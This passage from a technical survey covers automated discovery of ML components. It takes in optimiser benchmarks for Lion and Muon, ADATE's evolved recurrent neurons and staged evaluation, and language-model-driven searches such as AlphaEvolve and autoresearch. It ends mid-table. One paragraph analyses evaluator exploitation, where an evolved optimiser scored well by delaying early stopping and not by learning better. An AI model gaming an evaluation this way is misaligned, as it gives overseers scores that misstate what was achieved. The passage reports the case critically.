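Two independent groups tested Lion on language models in 2025. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared 11 optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tuned up to eight settings for each optimiser, one at a time, and repeated this until nothing improved. They calculated each optimiser's speed-up by dividing the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss by the amount the optimiser needed. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and a rival needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

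The usual AdamW baseline was weak. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training with AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as those claimed for many new optimisers. Copying settings from one optimiser to another is also unfair, since Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Rankings partway through training can mislead too, because the optimisers' loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls.

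Lion was at most 5 per cent slower than a well-tuned AdamW and sometimes slightly faster. Its disadvantage grew with model size, and Wen and colleagues left it out of their largest runs.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) and reached a similar conclusion. On models with 124 million parameters, Lion gained from larger batches and beat AdamW when its learning rate rose more gradually at the start of training. On models with 720 million parameters, it fell behind even with batches of a million tokens. The two benchmarks' agreement about Lion is stronger evidence because they disagree about which optimiser is best. Wen and colleagues attribute that disagreement largely to batch sizes and tuning.

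For language models, Lion's lasting advantage is probably its lower memory use. Neither benchmark repeated the image experiments, where the original gains were larger.

### Transfer between datasets

AutoLR, a smaller system that evolves optimisers by genetic programming, provides some evidence on transfer. Its developers ran it nine times on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They then compared two of the evolved optimisers with three standard ones on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, retuning all five for each dataset with the same method.

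One of the evolved optimisers, ADES, uses a squared running quantity in a way that its developers had not seen before. It had the highest test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, though its lead over a standard form of momentum could easily be chance ($p = 0.27$). On CIFAR-10, which the search did not use, it did slightly better than two of the three standard optimisers, Adam and RMSprop. The formula therefore transferred, with new constants, from one small image-classification problem to another, but these problems differ much less from each other than Lion's proxies do from a language model.

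The other evolved optimiser had the best score of the whole search but did worst on both datasets afterwards. It moves each weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of the gradient. During the search, training stopped early if a network went several epochs without improving. The developers suspect that small, steady steps kept delaying this stop, so these networks trained for longer. If so, this is evaluator exploitation, in which a candidate raises its score through a flaw in the evaluation rather than through better learning.

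This complicates the claim in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) that its evolved optimiser, which also uses signs, is independent support for Lion's approach. Several searches may have found sign updates because these updates work well, or because short evaluations favour them. The 2025 search trained each network for only 500 steps, and it is unknown whether its optimiser's settings suit longer training. Chen and colleagues also note that hand-designed methods had already used signs, one in 1993 and another, signSGD, in 2018.

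### The faster optimisers that the search could not reach

In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the fastest optimisers all multiplied gradients by matrices. One of these was Muon, which people designed in 2024. Lion reduces each number in the update to 1 or −1, whereas Muon treats a layer's update as a whole matrix and adjusts it to be about equally strong in every direction. This adjustment requires repeated matrix multiplication, which the Lion search did not include among its functions, so it could not have found Muon even with more computing power. AutoML-Zero included matrix multiplication but lacked the computing power to train anything large with it.

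Muon's advantage also shrinks with scale. The best speed-up over AdamW was 1.4 times for the smallest models and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At the larger size, average scores on ten standard tests were no better than AdamW's. Wen and colleagues predict from these results that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a typical amount of data.

Results from October 2026 are more favourable to Muon. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained and fine-tuned with Muon solved an average of 33.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems over three fine-tuning runs, against 27.8 per cent with AdamW used for both stages. These averages do not show how much the result would vary if the initial training were repeated. Muon also had the higher average in five of six comparisons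 on fine-tuning existing models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Which optimiser wins can also depend on whether the test fixes the amount of data or the training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. With equal amounts of data, Muon won every main comparison. With equal training time, it still won on images but lost on language, because its own calculations took up more than half of the running time. Anyone writing the evaluation function for a program search has to make the same choice. On those language models, scoring candidates after a fixed number of steps would favour Muon, while scoring them after a fixed number of seconds would favour AdamW.

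## New recurrent neurons and staged evaluation (2022–2023)

A new optimiser must suit many kinds of network to be of much use. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues gave ADATE the narrower task of writing a new kind of neuron for one dataset at a time. The new neurons beat the LSTM, a standard neuron for sequential data, on seven of the eight datasets. Each search tried about a billion candidates and tested nearly all of them for about a tenth of a second each. On the Østfold University College website, Olsson calls this kind of work the most important use of ADATE.

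### A neuron as a function

A recurrent network reads a time series, such as 500 successive measurements of an engine's sound, one step at a time. Each neuron carries something forward from one step to the next. The simplest kind carries only its output $y$, and computes the next output from the current input $x$ and the current output. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in the 1990s, also carries an internal state $s$:

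$$\left(s^{(t+1)},\, y^{(t+1)}\right) = f\!\left(x^{(t)},\, s^{(t)},\, y^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the target function. Olsson and colleagues allowed it four states. They also let a neuron distinguish its own output from those of the other neurons in its layer, and read the first state of each of those other neurons.

ADATE writes $f$, and gradient descent fits the weights. A candidate contains calls such as `lc0(...)`, which multiply each item in a list by a trained weight and add up the results. There are five sets of weights, `lc0` to `lc4`, which are fitted from scratch whenever the system tests a candidate. AADC, a software library, computes the gradients by differentiating each new neuron automatically.

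In simplified notation, the LSTM looks like this:

```
z = tanh(lc0(inputs, outputs))                  # new information
i = sigmoid(lc1(inputs, state, outputs))        # input gate
f = sigmoid(1 + lc2(inputs, state, outputs))    # forget gate
s = f * state + i * z                           # new state
o = sigmoid(lc3(inputs, s, outputs))            # output gate
y = o * tanh(s)                                 # new output
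```

The sigmoid function returns a number between 0 and 1, so each gate sets the fraction of a signal that passes through. The forget gate sets how much of the old state the neuron keeps. Before training, when the weighted sums are close to zero, the forget gate's value is about 0.73, so the neuron loses about a quarter of its state at every step. To keep half of a state for 500 steps, training has to raise this value to 0.9986 and hold it there.

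At 324 bits, the program is far too large for a blind search to find, but a user can give it to ADATE as a starting program.

### A small neuron, line by line

One of the eight tasks was to simulate a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. The network receives the position of each pendulum's centre of gravity and predicts the positions one step later. ADATE produced this small neuron for it, shown here with more readable names:

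```
fun g s = (s, s, s, s, s - s * s)

g (tanh (relu (lc2 inputs + state)
         - lc1 (lc0 otherStates :: inputs)))
```

From the inside outwards, it works as follows:

1. `lc2 inputs + state` takes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds the neuron's own previous state at full strength, with no gate.
2. `relu`, the rectifier, replaces a negative total with zero.
3. `lc0 otherStates` takes a weighted sum of the other neurons' states. The neuron puts the result at the front of the list of inputs, and `lc1` takes a weighted sum of the longer list.
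4. The neuron subtracts this second total from the first, and the `tanh` of the difference is the new state.
5. The helper `g`, which ADATE invented, copies the state into all four slots, although this neuron reads only the first. The output is $s - s^2$.

Suppose the previous state is 0.4, the weighted sum in step 1 is 0.3 and the total in step 3 is 0.2. The rectifier passes on 0.7, the new state is $\tanh(0.5)$, or 0.46, and the output is 0.25, which is close to its maximum. A state near −1 gives an output near −2, so the neuron responds far more strongly to negative states than to positive ones.

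Positive states last longer, though. If every weighted sum were zero, a state of 0.4 would still be about 0.12 after 100 steps, whereas a negative state would vanish at the next step.

This neuron had a mean squared error of 0.139 on validation data, against 0.146 for the LSTM. ADATE's best neuron for the task was much larger and had an error of 0.094. A neuron at the other end of the Pareto front, which had no internal state and only applied a rectifier to a weighted sum, had an error of 0.176. Every program on the front was smaller than the LSTM.

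### What the search could change

ADATE could change everything inside the neuron, including what each state stores. It could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and three activation functions: tanh, the rectifier and `srelu`, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips anything outside that range. It often combined these into new activation functions. Olsson and colleagues left out if-expressions after some early trials.

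Each search changed only the neuron. Each network had one recurrent layer of at most 128 neurons, followed by a tanh layer and a linear layer. It trained with the Adam optimiser on 320,000 examples, counting repeats, in batches of four. Before each search, Olsson and colleagues chose the number of neurons that worked best for an LSTM. They then tried 512 random settings of Adam and its learning-rate schedule with the LSTM, and used the best for the evolved neurons too.

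This arrangement favours the LSTM at first, because the settings suit it. But ADATE then tried a billion neurons under the same settings and could select those that happened to suit them. It would also have rejected an excellent neuron that needed a different learning rate. In a 2015 search for a better LSTM, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues instead tuned hyperparameters during the search. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the 2015 search tried about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons.

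### Three stages of testing

The table shows ADATE's three evaluation stages for a network of 64 neurons and a series of 100 steps. The last two columns are calculated from figures given by Olsson and colleagues, assuming 0.1 second for the first stage.

| Stage | Neurons | Training examples | Time steps | Time per candidate | Candidates, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5,000 | last 5 | 0.1 second | 1,000,000,000 |
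| 2 | 16 | 40,000 | 100 | 4 minutes | 390,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 320,000 | 100 | 9 hours | 3,000 |

The second stage uses eight times as many examples as the first, four times as many neurons and 20 times as many steps. Since every neuron connects to every other, four times as many neurons means 16 times as many connections, so the cost rises by a factor of

$$\frac{40{,}000}{5{,}000} \times \left(\frac{16}{4}\right)^2 \times \frac{100}{5} = 8 \times 16 \times 20 = 2{,}560.$$

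From the second stage to the third, the number of steps stays the same:

$$\frac{320{,}000}{40{,}000} \times \left(\frac{64}{16}\right)^2 = 8 \times 16 = 128.$$

A full test therefore takes $2{,}560 \times 128$, or about 328,000, times as long as a first test. ADATE tries to spend equal time on each stage, so first tests get a third of the total time. In that third, it can screen about 109,000 times as many candidates as it could test in full using all the time.

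Spending equal time on each stage also determines how strict the stages must be. If the second test takes 2,560 times as long as the first, only one candidate in 2,560 can advance to it. Olsson and colleagues say only that less than 1 per cent of candidates usually passed each stage. If 1 per cent had passed the first stage, the second would have taken more than 25 times as long as the first.

These numbers are consistent with the reported size of the searches, each of which ran for about three days on 500 to 1,000 processor cores. By the budget formula, a third of that time is enough for 430 to 860 million first tests at 0.1 second each, or twice as many on the datasets where a test could take 0.05 second. If every neuron had been given the full test, the same machines would have tested 4,000 to 8,000 neurons.

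The real speed-up was probably smaller. The squared terms assume that running time is proportional to the number of connections, but with only four neurons, much of that time is overhead that hardly grows with the network. A full test would then take less than nine hours.

### Losing the slow starters

Staged evaluation saves time only if early results predict later ones. A neuron that learns slowly but would eventually outperform the rest may fail the first test, and ADATE then never measures its final performance.

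Rawal and Miikkulainen (2018), in *From Nodes to Networks*, observed this problem while evolving recurrent neurons to predict the next word in a text. They compared the LSTM with evolved neurons and with one that another group had found by reinforcement learning. The LSTM learned fastest at first but finished with the highest error. A search that ranked neurons after 10 of the 40 passes through the data would have selected the LSTM.

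To fix this, Rawal and Miikkulainen trained a second network to predict a neuron's final error from its first 10 results, with an error of about 3 per cent. Searches that selected by these predictions found better neurons than searches that selected by the tenth result. To build and check the predictor, they had to train 2,000 networks in full, at two hours each on a graphics processor, or about 4,000 hours in total. Using it saved about 4,500 hours in one search of 3,000 candidates, only slightly more than it took to build and check, but they ran ten searches.

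ADATE's first stage was far more drastic than stopping after a quarter of the training. For the engine recordings, it used only the last five of the 500 steps in each series, or 1 per cent. Remembering what happened 100 steps earlier could not help a neuron at this stage. Any neurons with a good long memory that passed did so for other reasons, and similar neurons may well have failed.

### Results on eight datasets

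Olsson and colleagues used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for a final test that they ran only once. The losses below are cross-entropies, except for the pendulum, where they are mean squared errors.

| Dataset | Steps | LSTM loss | New loss | LSTM accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordB (engine faults) | 500 | 0.510 | 0.140 | 75.9% | 95.0% |
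| 3W (oil-well faults) | 64 | 0.517 | 0.303 | 80.4% | 93.4% |
| WISDM (phone user's activity) | 40 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Double pendulum | 128 | 0.154 | 0.110 | | |
| LSST (astronomical objects) | 36 | 1.598 | 1.183 | 47.8% | 62.7% |
| Crop (satellite images) | 46 | 0.796 | 0.661 | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| Insect wingbeat | 22 | 1.120 | 1.029 | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 140 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 94.9% | 94.7% |

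On FordB, the new neuron made about a fifth as many mistakes as the LSTM. Cross-entropy fell from 0.510 to 0.140, so the probability the network typically assigned to the right answer rose from about 60 to 87 per cent.

The FordB neuron passes information through three of its states in turn, so an output can directly influence the output four steps later. A signal can therefore cross the 500-step series in 125 jumps, which gives it fewer chances to fade. Olsson and colleagues think this may explain the large gain, but they could not fully analyse the neuron.

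Two of the LSST neuron's states hold weighted sums of the inputs from the previous two steps, which the neuron combines with the current inputs. This amounts to a small convolution, the sliding filter that image networks use, although ADATE did not start with a convolution function. The neuron then passes the result through a rectifier and adds it to its previous output. Since a rectifier never returns a negative number, the output never falls, and the neuron in effect accumulates evidence over the 36 steps.

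Bugs in the custom training code are unlikely to explain the gains. Olsson and colleagues trained LSTMs in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and compared the results with those from their own code. They also rebuilt one of the new neurons in TensorFlow and found no significant difference.

Chance is unlikely to explain the results on the seven successful datasets, where p-values ranged from $10^{-5}$ down to about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. The tests compare the predictions of two trained networks on the same test examples, so they do not measure how much the results would change after retraining the networks from different starting weights or repeating the search.

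### Reused validation data

Olsson and colleagues used the validation data to tune the hyperparameters, to choose the best of 16 checkpoints in each full training run, to score ADATE's candidates and to pick the final neuron. Only the first two uses applied to the LSTM, so overfitting should affect the evolved neurons more.

The pendulum results fit this expectation. From validation to test data, the LSTM's error rose by 5 per cent and the best evolved neuron's by 17 per cent. But the evolved neuron kept most of its advantage, with an error 36 per cent below the LSTM's on validation data and 29 per cent below on test data.

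Olsson and colleagues also blame overfitting for the failure on ECG5000, but there may also have been almost no room for improvement. *ROCKET* (2019), which introduced a fast method for classifying time series, lists the accuracy of eight very different methods on this dataset, all between 93.4 and 94.7 per cent. The labels may limit accuracy. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the archive that holds the dataset, reports that software assigned the heartbeat types and that no clinician's labels were used. The audit also traces all 5,000 heartbeats to one long recording of a single patient, so even a better score would not show that a neuron works for other people.

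### Comparison with stronger methods

The 2022 experiments used only the LSTM as a baseline, although Olsson and colleagues mention newer recurrent neurons that sometimes beat it. The LSTM is also a fairly weak baseline for this kind of data. In *Bake off redux*, Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) compared time-series classifiers on 112 datasets, and the two best, MultiROCKET+Hydra and HIVE-COTE 2, are not recurrent networks. ROCKET, a predecessor of MultiROCKET+Hydra, passes each series through many random filters and trains only a simple classifier on the results.

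Three of ADATE's datasets allow a rough comparison:

| Dataset | LSTM | ADATE neuron | ROCKET | Training series, ADATE | Training series, ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordB | 75.9% | 95.0% | 80.6% | about 1,900 | 3,636 |
| Crop | 74.2% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 12,000 | 7,200 |
| ECG5000 | 94.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 2,500 | 500 |

The ROCKET figures come from the archive's official split into training and test data, while Olsson and colleagues made their own split. This matters most for FordB. According to *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), its official training recordings were made in normal conditions and its test recordings in noisy ones. A random split makes the test much easier, because most of the test recordings are then as quiet as the training ones.

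Olsson and colleagues may not have used the noisy recordings. They report 3,836 series, but *TimePoint* (2025) lists 3,636 for training and 810 for testing, or 4,446 in total. The reported number differs from the training count by one digit, which suggests that it is a misprint and that the search used only the training file.

The closely related FordA dataset has quiet recordings in both its training and test sets. On it, ROCKET reaches 94.5 per cent and the best of the eight methods reaches 97.1. ADATE's 95.0 per cent on FordB is in the same range. Even on the official, noisy FordB test, InceptionTime, a convolutional network, reaches 93.7 per cent. So the evolved neuron probably raised a poor recurrent network to about the level of good existing methods. Olsson and colleagues did not claim more, since they aimed for a reliable comparison with the LSTM and did not prepare the data elaborately.

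The accuracies for Crop are probably all too high, because the dataset contains duplicates. Swelam and colleagues found that 2,753 of the 16,800 official test series are exact copies of training series. MiniRocket, a relative of ROCKET, classified 99 per cent of the copies correctly but only 72 per cent of the rest. Dividing the data randomly would not remove such copies. ADATE's network also had more training data than ROCKET, which could account for its lead of 2.5 points.

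The search also used more computing time than the LSTM baseline. At nine hours per full run, testing 512 settings for the LSTM would take about 4,700 core-hours, while the search took 36,000 to 72,000. Real and colleagues had given their hand-designed baselines as much computing power as their search. More tuning would hardly have closed the 19-point gap on FordB, but it might have made a difference on Crop and the insect data, where the gaps were about three points.

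### One neuron for each dataset

Olsson and colleagues advise against reusing a neuron on a different kind of data, because ADATE adapts each one so closely to its own dataset. They intended this specialisation, and their test data came from the same source as the training data. For Dang, the same tendency had been a problem, because his later initialisation rules worked only on the images used in the search.

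Rawal and Miikkulainen measured what happens when a neuron changes fields. Their language neuron had clearly beaten the LSTM at predicting words. They put it into a small network that predicts the next notes in classical piano music, and scored the networks by F-measure:

| Neuron | Score on music |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.548 |
| Evolved for language | 0.49 |
| Found by reinforcement learning for language | 0.48 |
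| Evolved for music | 0.599 |

Both language neurons did worse than the LSTM, and a neuron evolved for music did better. The music neuron uses one internal memory, while the language neuron uses two. The LSTM seems to be a good compromise that a search can beat on one kind of data while doing worse on another.

ADATE's neurons may have more in common than the advice against reuse implies. The best programs for Crop, FordB, the insect data and WISDM all contain two intermediate values with the same machine-generated names, `VDBC64A` and `VDBC64B`. All four store the second value as the first state, copy the third state into the fourth, and compute the output by subtracting something from the first value. Four unrelated searches would be very unlikely to produce the same names and layout, so these neurons probably descend from one earlier program. If so, part of their advantage over the LSTM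 could be general, and the three days per dataset don't include the time spent finding that program. Testing the shared layout on all eight datasets would show how much of the gain needed a separate search.

Olsson and colleagues suggest running ADATE on hundreds of datasets at once to find a neuron that is better in general, though they expect specialised neurons to still do better on the data they were designed for. A specialised neuron takes tens of thousands of core-hours to find, and it is harder to install than a new learning rate because standard software doesn't include it. The effort makes most sense for an organisation that will run the same detector for years, such as one that monitors engines or oil wells.

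### Oil wells and machine tools

A year later, Magnusson, Olsson and Tran (2023) returned to oil wells in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Oil Well Event Prediction*. They compared an evolved neuron with two established types of recurrent network, including the LSTM, on a public dataset. The evolved neuron reached 94.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for the established networks. They report that it also beat every other published solution for the dataset.

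How well the test scores predict such a detector's performance on a new well depends on how the researchers divided the data. The 2022 experiments used 2,864 separate time windows from the 1,984 instances in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *3W dataset* (2019), so some instances must have supplied more than one. If windows from the same instance were in both the training and test data, a network could score well partly by recognising that instance.

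Nguyen, Olsson and Haugen (2024), in *Automatic Synthesis of Recurrent Neurons for Imitation Learning From CNC Machine Operators*, evolved neurons to imitate how the operators of a computer-controlled cutting machine adjust its speeds. They compared these neurons with a wider set of alternatives, including transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The evolved neurons had the lowest error rates for both adjustments studied. The paper reports an error reduction of 20 per cent for one adjustment and 270 per cent for the other. Error cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the second figure probably means that the alternatives' error was about three or four times as high.

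## Language models as the source of code changes (2023–2026)

ADATE tried about a billion neurons for each dataset because nothing guided it towards sensible edits. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human code and on papers about training networks, so they can propose a new optimiser or an extra penalty in a single step. Since 2023, several groups have used them as the variation operator in an evolutionary search. These searches test hundreds or thousands of candidates and work on code far too large for ADATE. Evolution may account for little of their success, though, because simpler ways of using the same models often do as well.

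### Better guesses at a higher price

The bit counts used for ADATE also show how a language model helps program search. Like a blind search, the model gives every possible edit a probability, but that probability depends on the surrounding code and the instructions. If it proposes replacing Adam with AdamW in one answer out of 50, that edit takes less than six bits to specify, however many symbols it contains, and the search should find it within about 50 proposals.

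The same reasoning suggests that language models have a weakness, because they concentrate the search on code that resembles existing code. For example, the error estimate that ADATE evolved for C4.5 applies tanh three times in a row to an error rate. Programmers don't write that, so a model trained on their code would probably propose it very rarely, perhaps less often than a blind search would.

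Language-model proposals also cost money. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source search system from Sakana AI, and got 25 to 40 generations per dollar. At that price, a billion proposals would cost $25 million to $40 million, whereas ADATE's cost almost nothing. But when testing a candidate takes hours of training, a few cents for a better one adds little to the total cost.

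### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was the first well-known system of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and required each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. It used millions of samples from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files with hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. One evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing time.

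The user supplies an evaluation function and a working program, with comments that mark the blocks AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The loop is:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration. The database favours high scores but also keeps different kinds of program, so that one early success doesn't take over.
2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and instructions. The user can add equations or research papers.
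3. A language model replies with pairs of snippets, each pair giving some lines to find and the lines that replace them. In 2025 a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied many cheap proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluation function, usually in stages of increasing difficulty.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

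Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. The prompt shows the current program, which is 86.2 per cent accurate, and an earlier one at 79.6 per cent. In a single reply, the model doubles the network's blocks from three to six and replaces Adam with AdamW. ADATE would have needed a long chain of transformations to make the same edit. The drawback is that both changes get a single score, so a higher score doesn't show which one helped.

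Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises keeping prompts below 200,000 tokens, because longer prompts dilute the model's attention and lead to worse edits. By default, the only code in the prompt is the code the model is allowed to change.

### The kernel that helps train Gemini

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator chip. Kernels for matrix multiplication cut large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and the chip's memory. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the rule that picks the tile size for a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. They collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of the shapes and tested the resulting rule on the other half.

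The evolved rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the rule written by experts, and total training time fell by 1 per cent. A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast takes 19 per cent less time to run, so a 1 per cent saving overall implies that the kernel had taken up about 5 per cent of training time. That is also the most that any further speedup of the kernel could have saved in total.

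The search also saved engineering time, though Google's two accounts differ on how much. Novikov and colleagues say that it replaced several months of work with days, while Google DeepMind, in its announcement, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks of work.

This target was much easier than an optimiser. The rule affects how fast the kernel runs but not what it computes, so a bad candidate can't harm the trained model. Scoring a candidate means timing a multiplication, with no training and no proxy task whose gains might not carry over. Users have since reported larger gains on other training code. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a roughly fourfold speed-up in training models of the forces between atoms, and Google Cloud says that the payments company Klarna doubled its training speed. These gains depend heavily on how well people had optimised the original code.

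### An evolved gradient-descent program

AlphaEvolve's best-known result in mathematics came from changing learning code. A fast way to multiply matrices corresponds to writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, each of which requires one multiplication. Gradient descent can be used to search for such sums. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that did this with Adam, and over 15 mutations it changed the optimiser, the initialisation, the loss and the hyperparameter ranges. The final program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method.

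Novikov and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with several original ideas, but most of the changes they print are familiar, though together they solved a problem that had been open for 56 years. AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW, made the starting values a fifth as large, added random noise in several places and penalised large numbers. The change most specific to the problem is a penalty that pulls each number towards a whole or half number, which helps because the evaluation function rounds the numbers before checking the answer. The prompt had asked for near-whole numbers, so the model was turning a human hint into code.

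### Loss functions and architectures

DiscoPOP, which Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2024, is a loss function written by a language model. It is for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Let $z$ measure how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this training, so that $z = 0$ at the start. A standard loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which falls steadily as $z$ rises. Lu and colleagues repeatedly showed GPT-4 the losses tried so far with their scores and asked for a new one. After about 100 candidates, each used to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters, they chose

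$$(1-s)\,\log(1+e^{-z}) + s\,e^{-z}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/0.05}}.$$

This formula switches from the standard loss to an exponential one as $z$ passes zero. Both losses were already known, but combining them creates a region near the starting point where the loss rises as the model favours the preferred answer more, from 0.79 at $z=-0.1$ to 0.87 at $z=0.1$. Gradient descent therefore begins by pushing the model away from the preferred answer. Further from zero the loss behaves normally, at 1.31 for $z=-1$ and 0.37 for $z=1$. Few people would have designed such a loss on purpose, yet it also did well on tasks that the search had not used, including summarisation.

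Genesys (2025), by Junyan Cheng, Peter Clark and Kyle Richardson, searches for new language-model architectures. Language-model agents propose a design, criticise it and write the code. The system stages evaluation by model size, training many designs with 14 million parameters and promoting fewer and fewer of them to larger sizes, up to 350 million. It trained 1,062 new designs, and the best beat established architectures on six of nine common benchmarks. Lion fell clearly behind AdamW on language only above 350 million parameters, so Genesys may have stopped at sizes too small to reveal a similar decline.

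ShinkaEvolve (2025) is designed to use fewer candidates. It rejects edits that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several language models to use. Its developers used it to write a loss function that spreads work evenly among the sub-networks of a language model. In their best-known test, it found a record packing of 26 circles in a square in 150 generations, for about $12.

Part of that efficiency came from the prompt, which included the record to beat, a suggested software library and advice to put larger circles in the middle. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt, and it found the same packing every time. With a prompt that contained little beyond the problem itself, it succeeded in one run out of three.

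### Whole pipelines

In *MLEvolve*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) let the search rewrite everything from data preparation to the final predictions. They tested it on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. For each competition, the system had 12 hours on one graphics processor and could make up to 500 attempts, running three at a time. If it used all 500, each attempt could take about four minutes on average.

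MLEvolve's programs would have won medals in 65.3 per cent of the competitions. The next-best system, AIBuildAI, reached 63.1 per cent with twice the time and a different language model. AIDE, an early system, is listed at 17.1 per cent with a 2024 model. Much of the progress from AIDE to MLEvolve could therefore come from better language models.

Du and colleagues also removed parts of MLEvolve while keeping the language model the same. The full system won medals in 82 per cent of 22 easier competitions. Without its main search method, which lets separate lines of attempts borrow from each other, it won medals in 68 per cent, a difference of three competitions. Each program is specific to one competition and often builds on large pre-trained networks, so the medals don't show whether a new training method would work on a larger model.

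### A training script and five minutes

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is far simpler. A coding agent edits one file, which contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop. It may not edit the file that prepares the data and measures the score. Each version trains for exactly five minutes, excluding start-up. The agent hill-climbs with a single program, keeping each edit that improves the score and undoing the rest.

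The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared code-editing agents with ordinary hyperparameter tuners on this task. The tuners could change only 14 existing settings in the script, such as learning rates and the number of layers. Every method had three runs and 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 attempts.

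| Method | Average best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | 0.991 | |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9910 | 0.0001 |
| Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE, an ordinary tuner | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

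Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agents fell short of the best tuner. But for Claude Opus 4.6 the gap is only 0.0002, a small fraction of the variation between runs, so the result is better described as a tie. A tie still counts against code editing, because the agent could rewrite the whole training script and gained no more than a tuner that adjusted 14 numbers. The comparison also favours the agents, because it leaves out the time the language models spent writing edits.

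Centaur combines the two approaches. A tuner chooses most of the settings, but in 30 per cent of attempts a language model is given the tuner's internal estimates and can replace its choices. Centaur had the best average result when it used Opus. The agents without a tuner seemed bad at learning from their own records, and some language-model methods restricted to the 14 settings ran out of memory about as often as random guessing did.

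These results come from models available in early 2026, and the table shows that the results of code editing depend heavily on the model. The network was also small, with only about 50 million parameters. Ferreira and colleagues did not test whether the improvements carry over to larger networks or longer training. They may not, because the time limit favours changes that speed up early learning, as did the short tests that selected sparse-3, ADATE's rule for starting weights.

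### Hundreds of candidates against a billion

| System | Code it may change | Candidates | Time or work per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADATE (neurons) | one function | about 1,000,000,000 | mostly 0.1 second |
| FunSearch | one function, 10–20 lines | millions | up to 20 minutes |
| AlphaEvolve | marked blocks, up to hundreds of lines | thousands | seconds to about 100 compute-hours |
| Genesys | a model's architecture | 1,062 trained | training at one or more sizes |
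| MLEvolve | a whole pipeline | up to 500 per competition | about 4 minutes |
| DiscoPOP | one loss function | about 100 | fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model |
| autoresearch | one training script | about 300 a day | 5 minutes |

ADATE fully tested only about 3,000 of its billion neurons, about as many serious candidates as AlphaEvolve uses, so the gap between 300 candidates and a billion is smaller than it looks. A language model in effect replaces ADATE's low-compute first stages, because it filters out most bad ideas before anyone runs them.

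The two filters make different errors. ADATE's first stage ran every neuron, so it could pass a strange one that learned fast. A language model filters edits by their resemblance to good code, so it can pass a sensible-looking edit that does nothing and may never propose a strange one that would work.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

Since the language model does so much of the work, a fair test of evolution has to give the same model and budget to something simpler. Gideoni and colleagues tried two alternatives. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other also asks for a batch of programs, but then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. It never favours the higher-scoring ones. The table shows how often each alternative did at least as well as a purpose-built system:

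| Tasks | Budget | Purpose-built system | Independent samples | Samples that see earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
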